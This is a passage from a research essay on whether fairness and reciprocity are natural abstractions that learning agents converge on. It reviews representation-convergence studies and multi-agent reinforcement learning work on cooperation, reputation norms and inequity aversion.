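Kulveit's main complaint is that work on natural abstractions combines two ideas: that the world contains compact summaries that are useful in many contexts, and that many kinds of mind come to use them. Suppose a hundred networks with the same architecture and rewards all develop a variable for unequal division. They might have found a summary that, like the temperature of a gas, is useful to almost any agent because of how the world works. Or they might share the variable only because they have the same architecture and rewards. We would expect them to agree in either case. Kulveit accepts that natural latents, the variables in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, are one source of shared concepts. But he doesn't think they settle which concepts a particular learner will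 use, or how well those concepts survive when its goal changes.

His best example comes from image recognition. An ordinary classifier trained on photographs seems to have the concept of an apple, because it labels pictures "apple" when people would. But altering a picture of an apple so slightly that a person barely notices can make the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. Adjusting an image until the classifier rates it as apple-like as possible also produces something that doesn't match the human concept of an apple.

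Kulveit reports that Fort and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by giving classifiers each image at several resolutions and requiring consistent answers across them. The changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, an elephant image altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. Kulveit interprets this to mean that, to form the human concept of an elephant, the learner needed both photographs and an architecture that made it treat large and small views alike.

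Kulveit worries that the same could be true of goodness. Some people, including davidad, believe that language models have found a natural abstraction of good. Kulveit's example is Claude Opus 3, an earlier Anthropic model, which he thinks may be genuinely good. Its concept of goodness could still match ours in nearly all ordinary situations but diverge when a powerful system pursues it hard, as the classifier's concept of an apple does. He says he doesn't know whether the concept is natural or only convergent, but he considers the difference crucial to whether people could safely hand decisions to such systems.

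The human concept might fail in the same way. In *Dialogue*, Gabriel Alfour argues that our moral intuitions and theories work only close to regular experience and fail massively outside it. If he is right, humans may have no settled answer in extreme cases to compare with a machine's, so disagreement there would be hard to interpret.

The classifier example suggests a useful addition to the proposed test. Once researchers have found an apparent fairness variable, they could search for the situation that activates it most strongly. An exactly equal split between equal partners would support the interpretation, whereas a situation with no food to divide, such as three agents standing in an empty corner, would mean that the variable responds to something that merely accompanied fairness during training.

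### Can anyone tell the two hypotheses apart?

Several readers of Kulveit's post found the distinction unclear. Wings evolved more than once because physics allows few ways to fly, and a commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that this repeated evolution and the physical laws behind it are two aspects of the same phenomenon. By the same reasoning, if the structure of repeated dealings pushes every learner towards reciprocity, it seems arbitrary to say that the concept came from that pressure and not from the world.

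Another commenter focused on how much learners must have in common to agree. The natural abstraction hypothesis assumes only the nearly universal pressures to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. If learners agree only when they share more than this, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. The commenter was sympathetic to natural abstractions but guessed that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction.

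*Abstractions are not Natural* gives an example of how different goals alone might produce different concepts. Two agents see the same grid of 36 black and white pixels, and each can move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, one will probably form the concept "top half" and the other "rim", even though they have the same senses and the same environment.

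This is a thought experiment, but a defender of natural abstractions accepted the principle behind it. If learners with different goals or constraints failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis, as long as the goals rewarded general ability and the learners had acquired it. The two hypotheses therefore make different predictions. But a narrow agent may use only some of the natural concepts available in its environment, so an agent that has learned to play a single simple game provides little evidence for choosing between them.

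### Shared representations of images and text

Outside ethics, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared many networks directly and proposed that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and models that learn from either are supposed to recover the same world behind them.

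To compare a vision model with a language model, they took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model processed the pictures and the language model processed the captions. For each item, they found the *k* other items that each model represented as most similar to it, and calculated how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped:

alignment = average over items i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

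Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks also resembled each other more. But alignment between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that, on average, the two kinds of model shared fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

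They suggest three causes of convergence. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. The similarity between its representations of them will then approach

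f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and each of these identifies the event, the probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. Both models will therefore learn the same similarities. Colours provide a real example, since the statistics of images and of text both lead to roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

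But most observations don't identify events so completely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that models with access to different information cannot arrive at the same representation. This exception makes it harder to extend the hypothesis to ethics.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence between models came from how researchers measured it. Many similarity scores rise with the number of values in a representation, even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

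To correct for both effects, the team, based mainly at the Swiss university EPFL, shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they took the score τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and treated it as the new zero:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

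For instance, a raw score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Linear centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall structure, had seemed to rise steadily with the language model's ability, but the correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that compares the overall shape of two representations, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85, although the models agreed only on which items were neighbours and not on how far apart they were.

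Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local relationships rather than a common overall structure. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Huh and colleagues' main measurements used shared neighbours, so they largely hold. In a single comparison on 1,024 items, unrelated models would share neighbours at a rate of about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance, though far from full agreement.

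Philosophical critics object to inferring a shared reality from shared representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations are converging towards, since a probability distribution over events is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that agreement on structures useful for a task does not justify claims about a single underlying reality. These objections also matter for moral naturalism, because a moral concept that many networks share might be only a useful device.

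### From objects to values

Even if networks converged completely on objects and scenes, they might not converge on values. A learner that misjudges where an apple will fall learns from the error, whatever it wants the apple for. But agents may differ in which outcomes they group as good or bad, because what benefits one may be useless to another. The pixel game shows how different goals could lead agents to group the same facts differently.

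This argument is stronger against some moral concepts than others. Whether a partner returns favours is a fact about its behaviour, and an agent that gets it wrong will make bad predictions, just as with the apple. The case for convergence is therefore stronger for reciprocity than for kindness or goodness. Harm falls in between, because agents can agree that one of them has lost food, but an agent with no use for food may have no reason to represent the loss as a setback.

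The evidence from images and text is also limited because people chose and produced the data. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their hypothesis covers only systems that perform many tasks well, since a narrow system may find shortcuts. Small agents in a simulated orchard are narrow systems, so their failure to share a concept wouldn't count against the hypothesis.

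Agents that learn from each other's behaviour also share less of a common world than models that learn from photographs. A classifier's training doesn't change what an apple looks like, but what agents learn changes the behaviour they see from each other. If one population happens to start punishing thieves early on and another doesn't, their members will see quite different behaviour from then on, even if the program and the landscape are identical. Reinforcement learning can strengthen such accidental differences, because each agent learns from situations that its own choices helped to create.

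Local agreement between networks might not be enough for a moral concept either. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) illustrates local agreement with cars clustering near other cars and animals near other animals. Fairness has to connect situations that look very different, such as an unequal division of food and a skipped turn. Two networks could agree about which food divisions resemble each other without either connecting an unequal division to a skipped turn. A researcher who trains a probe on one kind of unfairness should therefore test it on another.

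### Where the predictions differ

All sides could expect agents to track reciprocity when they play the same repeated dilemma with the same architecture and rewards, so rerunning such an experiment from new random weights would not distinguish a natural concept from a convergent one. Having the agents share all their rewards, as in a hive, would not separate the views either, because Curry's theory also predicts that different problems produce different concepts. Researchers would need to keep the problem of cooperation fixed and change something else.

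| Change or test | If the concept is natural | If it is only convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents different goals | Capable agents still form it | It may change or disappear |
| Give them different architectures or senses | It reappears, though perhaps only at greater ability | It may depend on a particular design |
| Search for the situation that activates it most strongly | People recognise a clear case of the concept | The result may look arbitrary |
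| Test it on unfamiliar kinds of case | It still applies | It may work only near the training cases |

Researchers could test Soares's argument that other mechanisms can serve the same function as kindness by letting agents inspect each other's plans before every move, without changing the dilemma's payoffs. If he is right, the agents might cooperate reliably while tracking only what a partner is about to do, with no variable for past favours or the partner's welfare. Someone who thinks the structure of cooperation makes those concepts useful to nearly any agent should expect the agents to still form at least some of them.

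The two views also lead to different predictions about where agents would draw the line between cheating and honest delay. If repeated dilemmas have only a few stable solutions, separate populations should draw it in one of a few places. Soares's view suggests much wider variation, with patience and sensitivity to cheating differing from one kind of mind to another. Researchers could measure this variation by showing every population the same borderline partners and comparing which ones their networks represent as cheats.

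## Whether self-interested learning agents come to cooperate

The argument from cooperation assumes that self-interested agents will sometimes cooperate. If they never did, they would have little use for a variable that tracks who returns favours. Cooperation can be the better policy when agents meet repeatedly, but in experiments learning agents often fail to learn it, and most that succeed had some help from the designer.

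### What repetition makes possible

In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability δ. Suppose both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever.

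Steady cooperation is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat therefore works if there is at least an even chance of another round. The numerator is what a player gains by cheating once, so a greater temptation requires a more durable relationship. (If the players also discount later rewards, δ stands for the chance of another round multiplied by the discount factor.)

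This calculation shows that two grim-trigger players have no reason to stop cooperating, but it doesn't explain how they would come to play grim trigger. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change, whatever δ is, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1.

### Why learners often end up defecting

An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment and adjusts only to its own rewards. Early in training, two such learners act more or less at random, so neither agent's next move depends on what the other just did. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3, so both agents learn to defect. After that, an agent that tries cooperating once usually loses a point, and it has never met a partner that would have cooperated in return.

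Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested learners under conditions that should have made cooperation easy. The agents remembered both players' last moves, began as if both had just cooperated, and had a 95 percent chance of another round. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 2, for example, the threshold for grim trigger would again be 0.5, far below 0.95. Yet the agents cooperated reliably only when cooperation was the better move whatever the partner did, in which case the game is no longer a social dilemma.

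Cooperation emerges more easily in models of evolution. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that a few players of tit-for-tat, who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move, can spread through a population of defectors. They lose one round to each defector but do very well when they meet each other. Two learners that train only as a pair have no such minority from which cooperation could spread.

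Even a pair of agents does not always learn to defect. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 result in which Q-learners started with high estimates of their actions' value and trained against themselves. They learned a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move. So the outcome can depend on something as incidental as the agents' initial estimates.

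Training on human language is not enough to make self-interested agents cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary training on individual rewards pushed language models towards defecting in several social dilemmas, although the text they had learned from presumably included a great deal about cooperation.

### Gathering, Wolfpack and the shared orchard

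In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the sequential social dilemma and trained independent learners in two examples of it.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, which reappear after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if removal lasted a long time. When apples were plentiful, they rarely fired.

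In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the area that counted as close was wider. They cooperated in two ways. Either they found each other first and then hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited for its partner.

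The designers added nothing to the agents' own rewards in either game, so these are real cases of selfish agents behaving peacefully or working together. But they are weak evidence for anything like a moral concept. An agent can pick apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, whereas hitting the rival requires tracking it. Consistent with this, larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, so the peaceful agents there may simply have paid less attention to others. In Wolfpack, where joint hunting is the harder skill, larger networks were more cooperative.

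Agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more in both games, which is also the opposite of what the threshold might suggest. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival benefits the shooter only later, when it has the apples to itself. Patience encourages cooperation if others will retaliate against defection, but it also helps an agent plan an attack.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to share an orchard in their version of the game Commons Harvest, starting with one agent and gradually adding others. Apples regrow faster where more of them remain, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents ate everything and the harvest collapsed. Each agent gets the whole benefit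 of an apple it picks but bears only a share of the later loss, and that share shrinks as the group grows. In small groups, agents may therefore have benefited from their own restraint even without reciprocity.

They then measured how much of the others' rewards each agent would need to receive. An agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other *n* − 1 agents, who do the same:

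new reward for i = s × (i's own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

With seven agents, selfish policies turned into cooperative ones once *s* fell to somewhere between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, which earns no reward, *s* had to fall to between 0.25 and 0.29. At *s* = 1/7, or about 0.14, each agent would weight everyone's rewards equally, including its own. At 0.29, an agent still values an apple it picks about two and a half times as much as one picked by any other single agent. One agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples, living on its share of the others' harvest.

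These figures depend on the learning algorithm as well as the game. In a third environment, purely selfish agents would have done better by eating mushrooms that benefit everyone, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of other players failed to learn this. When agents don't cooperate, an experimenter therefore needs to check whether cooperation would have benefited them and they failed to learn it, or whether it would not have benefited them.

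### Agents built to reciprocate

Since selfish training so often produced defection, Lerer and Peysakhovich, who were then at Facebook AI Research, constructed a version of tit-for-tat for richer games. It works as follows:

1. Train one pair of agents on their individual rewards, which gives a selfish policy, and another pair on the sum of both rewards, which gives a cooperative policy.
2. Start a new game with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from it, simulate how the game would continue and estimate how much the partner has gained.
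3. When these gains pass a threshold, switch to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then return to cooperation.

They tested it on a game called Coins, in which a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was the other player's colour. Two selfish agents averaged 2 points each, two unconditional cooperators 68, and two reciprocators 63. Against a selfish agent, the unconditional cooperator lost 56 points and the reciprocator only 14. Grim trigger, a threat that works in theory, did no better than selfishness. Any departure from its own version of cooperative play triggered it, so two such agents soon ended up defecting and averaged 2 points.

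The designers supplied much of this behavior by training the cooperative policy on the partner's rewards and writing the retaliation rule themselves. A further experiment was closer to the proposed test. They fixed one player's strategy and trained a learner against it using only the learner's own reward. The learner exploited a partner that always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with one that returned cooperation and retaliated against defection.

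Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, try to get the same effect without using the partner's rewards. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then adds to its usual value estimate a second estimate with the roles swapped:

Q_coop = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂, a)

Here *a* is the agent's own action, *b* is the partner's, and *b̂* is the response the agent predicts. The last term uses the agent's own experience to estimate how good the situation would be if it were in the partner's place, and α sets the term's weight. Subtracting the term instead of adding it gives a hostile policy. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expected from a cooperator. If the total gets too high, the agent switches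 to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, a partner trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, exploited an agent that only used its cooperative policy. The partner earned 3.7 a round and the agent earned 0.7. When the agent could switch between cooperating and retaliating, the two together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. This worked even when the agent learned both policies while its partner was also learning in the same games. The method helped less in a small version of Clean Up. The pair earned 16 with switching, 18 with unconditional cooperation and 14 when both were PPO agents, but the ranking is uncertain because there were only five runs and the results varied widely. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the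 work.

Morri and colleagues present the method as requiring only the agent's own reward, with no access to the partner's policy. The reward claim is right, but their training formula averages over the partner's actual action probabilities. The swapped term also gives the agent a reason to benefit its partner, so if a researcher found a variable for the partner's welfare inside the agent, it would be there because Morri and colleagues had put it there. Here too, the PPO partner's result is more telling, because that agent learned to cooperate for purely selfish reasons.

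### Agents that account for each other's learning

Jakob Foerster and colleagues took a different approach in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as though its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent asks how its policy will change what the partner learns next. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the expected rewards, an ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The LOLA agent tries to increase

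V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Δθ₂ is the step the partner would take if it were an ordinary learner. The gradient ∇, taken with respect to θ₂, gives the direction that most improves the partner's reward, and η is the step size. This step depends on θ₁. If the first agent punishes defection, the partner improves its own reward by cooperating more, which benefits the first agent. The calculation therefore favours policies that reward the partner for cooperating.

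Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results, says this surprised the researchers, who had seen independent learners defect continually. Foerster and colleagues reported that differentiating through the partner's learning step was crucial for reciprocity.

LOLA agents are still selfish, since they value the partner's improvement only for its effect on themselves. But they need to know how the partner's reward changes with the partner's policy. *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent also uses its partner's parameters and assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Foerster and colleagues had a version that estimates the partner's policy from its behaviour instead. A later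 method, M-FOS, does not explicitly model the partner. Researchers call these methods opponent shaping.

Duque and colleagues reduced opponent shaping to a simple formula. In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would get on average from its current policy. Their method, Advantage Alignment, replaces an agent's advantage at time t with

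A₁(t) + βγ × [discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages] × A₂(t),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. If things have gone well for the agent so far, the sum in brackets is positive, and the agent becomes more likely to do what benefits its partner. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative, and it becomes more likely to do what hurts its partner. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA, under certain assumptions, contains a term of the same kind.

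Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a bargaining game, ordinary PPO agents demanded as much as possible of every item. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards shared well with each other but let selfish agents exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents let each item go to the agent that valued it more, and they resisted exploitation. The method also worked in Commons Harvest, where five copies of an agent shared an orchard with two exploiters. The best of ten trained agents scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and no other method averaged more than 0.94.

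The formula shows that much of this reciprocity comes from the designers. To compute A₂, the agent needs an estimate of its partner's value, which Duque and colleagues train on the partner's rewards. Multiplying the sum of the agent's own past advantages by A₂ then comes close to writing in the rule "return good for good and harm for harm". The reciprocity is also crude in larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for more than two agents, which multiplies the same sum by each other agent's advantage. The added term doesn't record who was responsible for past gains or losses, so an agent harmed by one neighbour gets the same push against all of them.

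Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google obtained cooperation with a much simpler method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), they trained small networks that could remember the whole game so far on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs differ from those above but give the same threshold of 0.5. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players that never learned. Each simple player cooperated with probabilities drawn at random, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

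Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other. The explanation builds on Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, and Weis and colleagues checked it step by step:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to identify a new partner's strategy during a game and to adapt to it. This is *in-context* learning, because the network's weights stay the same and only its memory of the game changes.
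2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it exploited the other's readiness to adapt, and drew it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They let two extortionists play each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating more, and further training strengthened the change until both cooperated.

The learners ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple players or told the learners at the start of each game what kind of partner they had. An agent that already knows its partner's type doesn't need to infer it from the partner's behaviour, so it never learns to adapt in ways its partner could influence.

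The result is limited to one game with two actions. With the simpler of the two learning algorithms, some pairs of extortionists moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. For the other algorithm, the researchers first trained the network to predict 200,000 games between simple players. But no agent was rewarded for its partner's success, and none saw its partner's parameters or any human data. The designers instead supplied a varied population, some of whose members happened to reward cooperation.

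### Reputation and choice of partner

In a large population, two agents may never meet twice. Cooperating can still benefit an agent if third parties find out how it behaved. This is called indirect reciprocity. In this literature, a social norm is a rule that gives an agent a good or bad reputation based on how it treated another agent and on the other agent's reputation.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 500 Q-learners in one-off prisoner's dilemmas with random partners. The agents saw their own reputation and their partner's. The norm made a large difference:

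| Norm | Defecting on a bad partner | Defecting on a good partner | Cooperating with a bad partner | Cooperating with a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | cooperation |
| Image scoring | bad | bad | good | good | defection |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | good | defection |

Under both of the norms that worked, an agent keeps its good reputation when it refuses to cooperate with a bad partner. Under the other two, refusing gives the agent a bad reputation, which probably explains why discriminating between partners did not spread. Cooperation under the successful norms still depended on enough agents learning to discriminate before defection took over, and stern judging needed fewer such agents than simple standing. Details of the learning algorithm also affected whether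 enough agents learned in time, and Chiva Gil thinks such details explain why earlier experiments with reputation had more discouraging results.

This kind of cooperation can be unfair. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. In each interaction, one agent could give up 1 point so that its partner gained 10. Agents could see whether a partner belonged to their own group, and the norm for judging behaviour could differ within and between groups. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

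When stern judging applied to everyone, the agents learned to be both cooperative and fair. When stern judging applied only within groups and image scoring applied between them, some populations still did so, but often only the majority received the benefits of cooperation. The group labels did not affect what any agent could give or receive. Selfish agents can therefore settle on a stable system of mutual help that excludes some of them. A network that learned to cooperate in such a population might track group membership rather than fairness.

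Both experiments left the payoffs unchanged but supplied the norm, which is already a theory of good and bad conduct. Smit and Santos also made learning easier. When an agent receives a benefit, it credits the benefit to its own last action in the same kind of situation, whether or not that action contributed to it. This builds in a link between giving and receiving that an ordinary learner would have to discover.

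Agents can also learn to assess reputation for themselves. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), one part of each agent judges others from direct experience and another from gossip. In a population of ten, removing either part reduced cooperation. The complete agents also cooperated more than LOLA agents. The designers still supplied a good deal, because they built in the means of forming and spreading opinions, though not a finished norm.

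When agents can choose their partners, they have another reason to cooperate, because others avoid defectors. Morri and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents saw each other's recent moves, chose whom to play with, and in effect learned tit-for-tat. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) likewise found that agents tended to select cooperators and avoid exploiters. However, agents that remembered only one past move cooperated less when they could also identify their partner. A cooperative agent then had to learn a separate response to each of many partners to avoid exploitation, while a defector could benefit as soon as it had learned to exploit one. Agents that remembered five or ten moves relied less on their partner's identity.

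### How much the designers supplied

The table runs roughly from the least help to the most.

| Added to the agent's own reward | Work | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leibo and colleagues; the selfish agents of Willis and colleagues | Peace amid plenty, restraint in small groups, joint hunting where it pays directly; otherwise mostly defection |
| Varied partners | Weis and colleagues | Cooperation, with some relapses |
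| Choice of partner | *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* | Cooperators attract partners |
| A public reputation and a norm | Chiva Gil; Smit and Santos | Cooperation under some norms, sometimes for the majority only |
| Knowledge of the partner's rewards or learning | *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*; Duque and colleagues | Strategies like tit-for-tat |
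| Concern for the partner's position and a rule for retaliation | Lerer and Peysakhovich; Morri and colleagues | Cooperation that resists exploitation |
| A share of everyone's rewards | Willis and colleagues | Cooperation once the share is large enough |

Designers can go further still and reward agents for equality itself, as with inequity aversion.

Nearly all the successes involve repeated interaction, although a public reputation can replace repetition by giving new partners information about an agent's past behaviour. Recognising partners also matters, but agents need information about how a partner behaves; labelling the partner only by name or type made cooperation harder in two separate experiments. Partner choice and reputation both help because they make others' treatment of an agent depend on how it has behaved.

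Two independent learners fail to cooperate because neither responds to the other's conduct early enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Most of these conditions solve that problem. A teacher that retaliates, a norm, or a population that happens to include some reciprocators provides that response from the start, and selfish agents can then learn from it. This supports the argument from cooperation, but some agent has to reciprocate before the selfish ones learn to.

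The agents trained by Weis and colleagues look like the best ones to examine internally for the proposed test. They cooperate only if they have learned to infer a partner's strategy from its moves, and their designers gave them no reputation, norm or stake in their partner's success. If their networks contained a variable for reciprocity, it would be hard to argue that the designers had put it there, except through their choice of the partners the agents played with.

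## Agents that are given, or evolve, a preference for fairness

The simplest way to make learning agents fair is to reward them for fairness. Most research on the subject does this by adding a social preference, a term that depends on what other agents receive, to each agent's reward. Agents built this way can't pass the proposed test, but researchers can still use them to study how a preference for fairness affects the agent that has it and its group. These effects matter to the argument from cooperation, because neither learning nor selection is likely to produce fair agents if fairness usually leaves them worse off.

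### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

The usual starting point is a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. If two players receive r₁ and r₂, the first player values the outcome at

U₁ = r₁ − α max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β max(r₁ − r₂, 0).

The weight α sets how much the player dislikes getting less than the other, and β sets how much it dislikes getting more. This kind of preference is called inequity aversion, and its two parts roughly correspond to envy and guilt. In larger groups, the formula averages the shortfalls and excesses over all the other players. Fehr and Schmidt thought α is larger than β for most people.

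In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0. The excess is 5, so the outcome is worth 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation is equal and still worth 3. Cooperating with a cooperator is therefore at least as good as exploiting it when

3 ≥ 5 − 5β, or β ≥ 0.4.

With enough guilt, inequity aversion makes mutual cooperation stable, even if the two players will never meet again. Mutual defection also remains stable. Because it leaves the players equal, it is still worth 1 to each, whereas a player who switches to cooperating alone gets 0 and falls 5 behind, which is worth −5α.

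The preference also doesn't help much at the start of training. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating yields 1.5 − 2.5α on average and defecting yields 3 − 2.5β. Cooperation is better only if β exceeds α by at least 0.6, whereas Fehr and Schmidt expected α to be at least as large as β in people. Two learners that began at random with typical human preferences would probably still end up defecting. Envy only makes cooperation harder in this game, because a player who falls behind can respond only by defecting.

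### Envy and guilt in learning agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave the preference to learning agents in games where they can do something about it. In richer games, one agent may eat an apple a moment before its neighbour does, and a formula that compared their rewards at each step would register a series of injustices. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, therefore had each agent compare running totals that fade with time:

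e(t) = γλ e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent received its ordinary reward minus penalties for differences between its total and the others' totals. It could also see everyone's totals, so a probe that recovered inequality from its network would prove very little.

Groups of five agents played two games, Clean Up and Harvest. In Clean Up, agents had to clean a river that began too dirty for any apples to grow. Harvest was set in a shared orchard much like Commons Harvest. Each apple was worth 1 point. In both games, an agent could fine another, which lowered its own score by 1 point and its target's by 50.

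Selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt and envy each helped, but not in the same game:

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Two of the five agents cleaned steadily, and the group harvested many apples | A small improvement when all five agents had it |
| **Envy** | No improvement | A large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

An agent in Clean Up that feels guilty about being ahead can quickly reduce the gap by cleaning, which produces apples for others. Envy leads agents to fine those who have more, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need only hold back, and a single envious agent could enforce this by fining the greedy ones. However, the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines.

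The benefit also disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality. Agents have trouble learning that overharvesting apples causes damage because the damage comes much later, whereas inequality appears almost at once. The preference for fairness therefore helped partly by giving agents an early signal of consequences they could not foresee. An agent with better foresight might need it less.

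The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That guilt weight would be too small to have an effect in the single prisoner's dilemma, where β has to reach 0.4, but here the penalty applies at every step while an agent is ahead. If γλ were 0.95, for example, the lead from one apple would add up to 20 over time. A β of 0.05 would cancel the whole value of the apple, provided the others ate nothing in the meantime.

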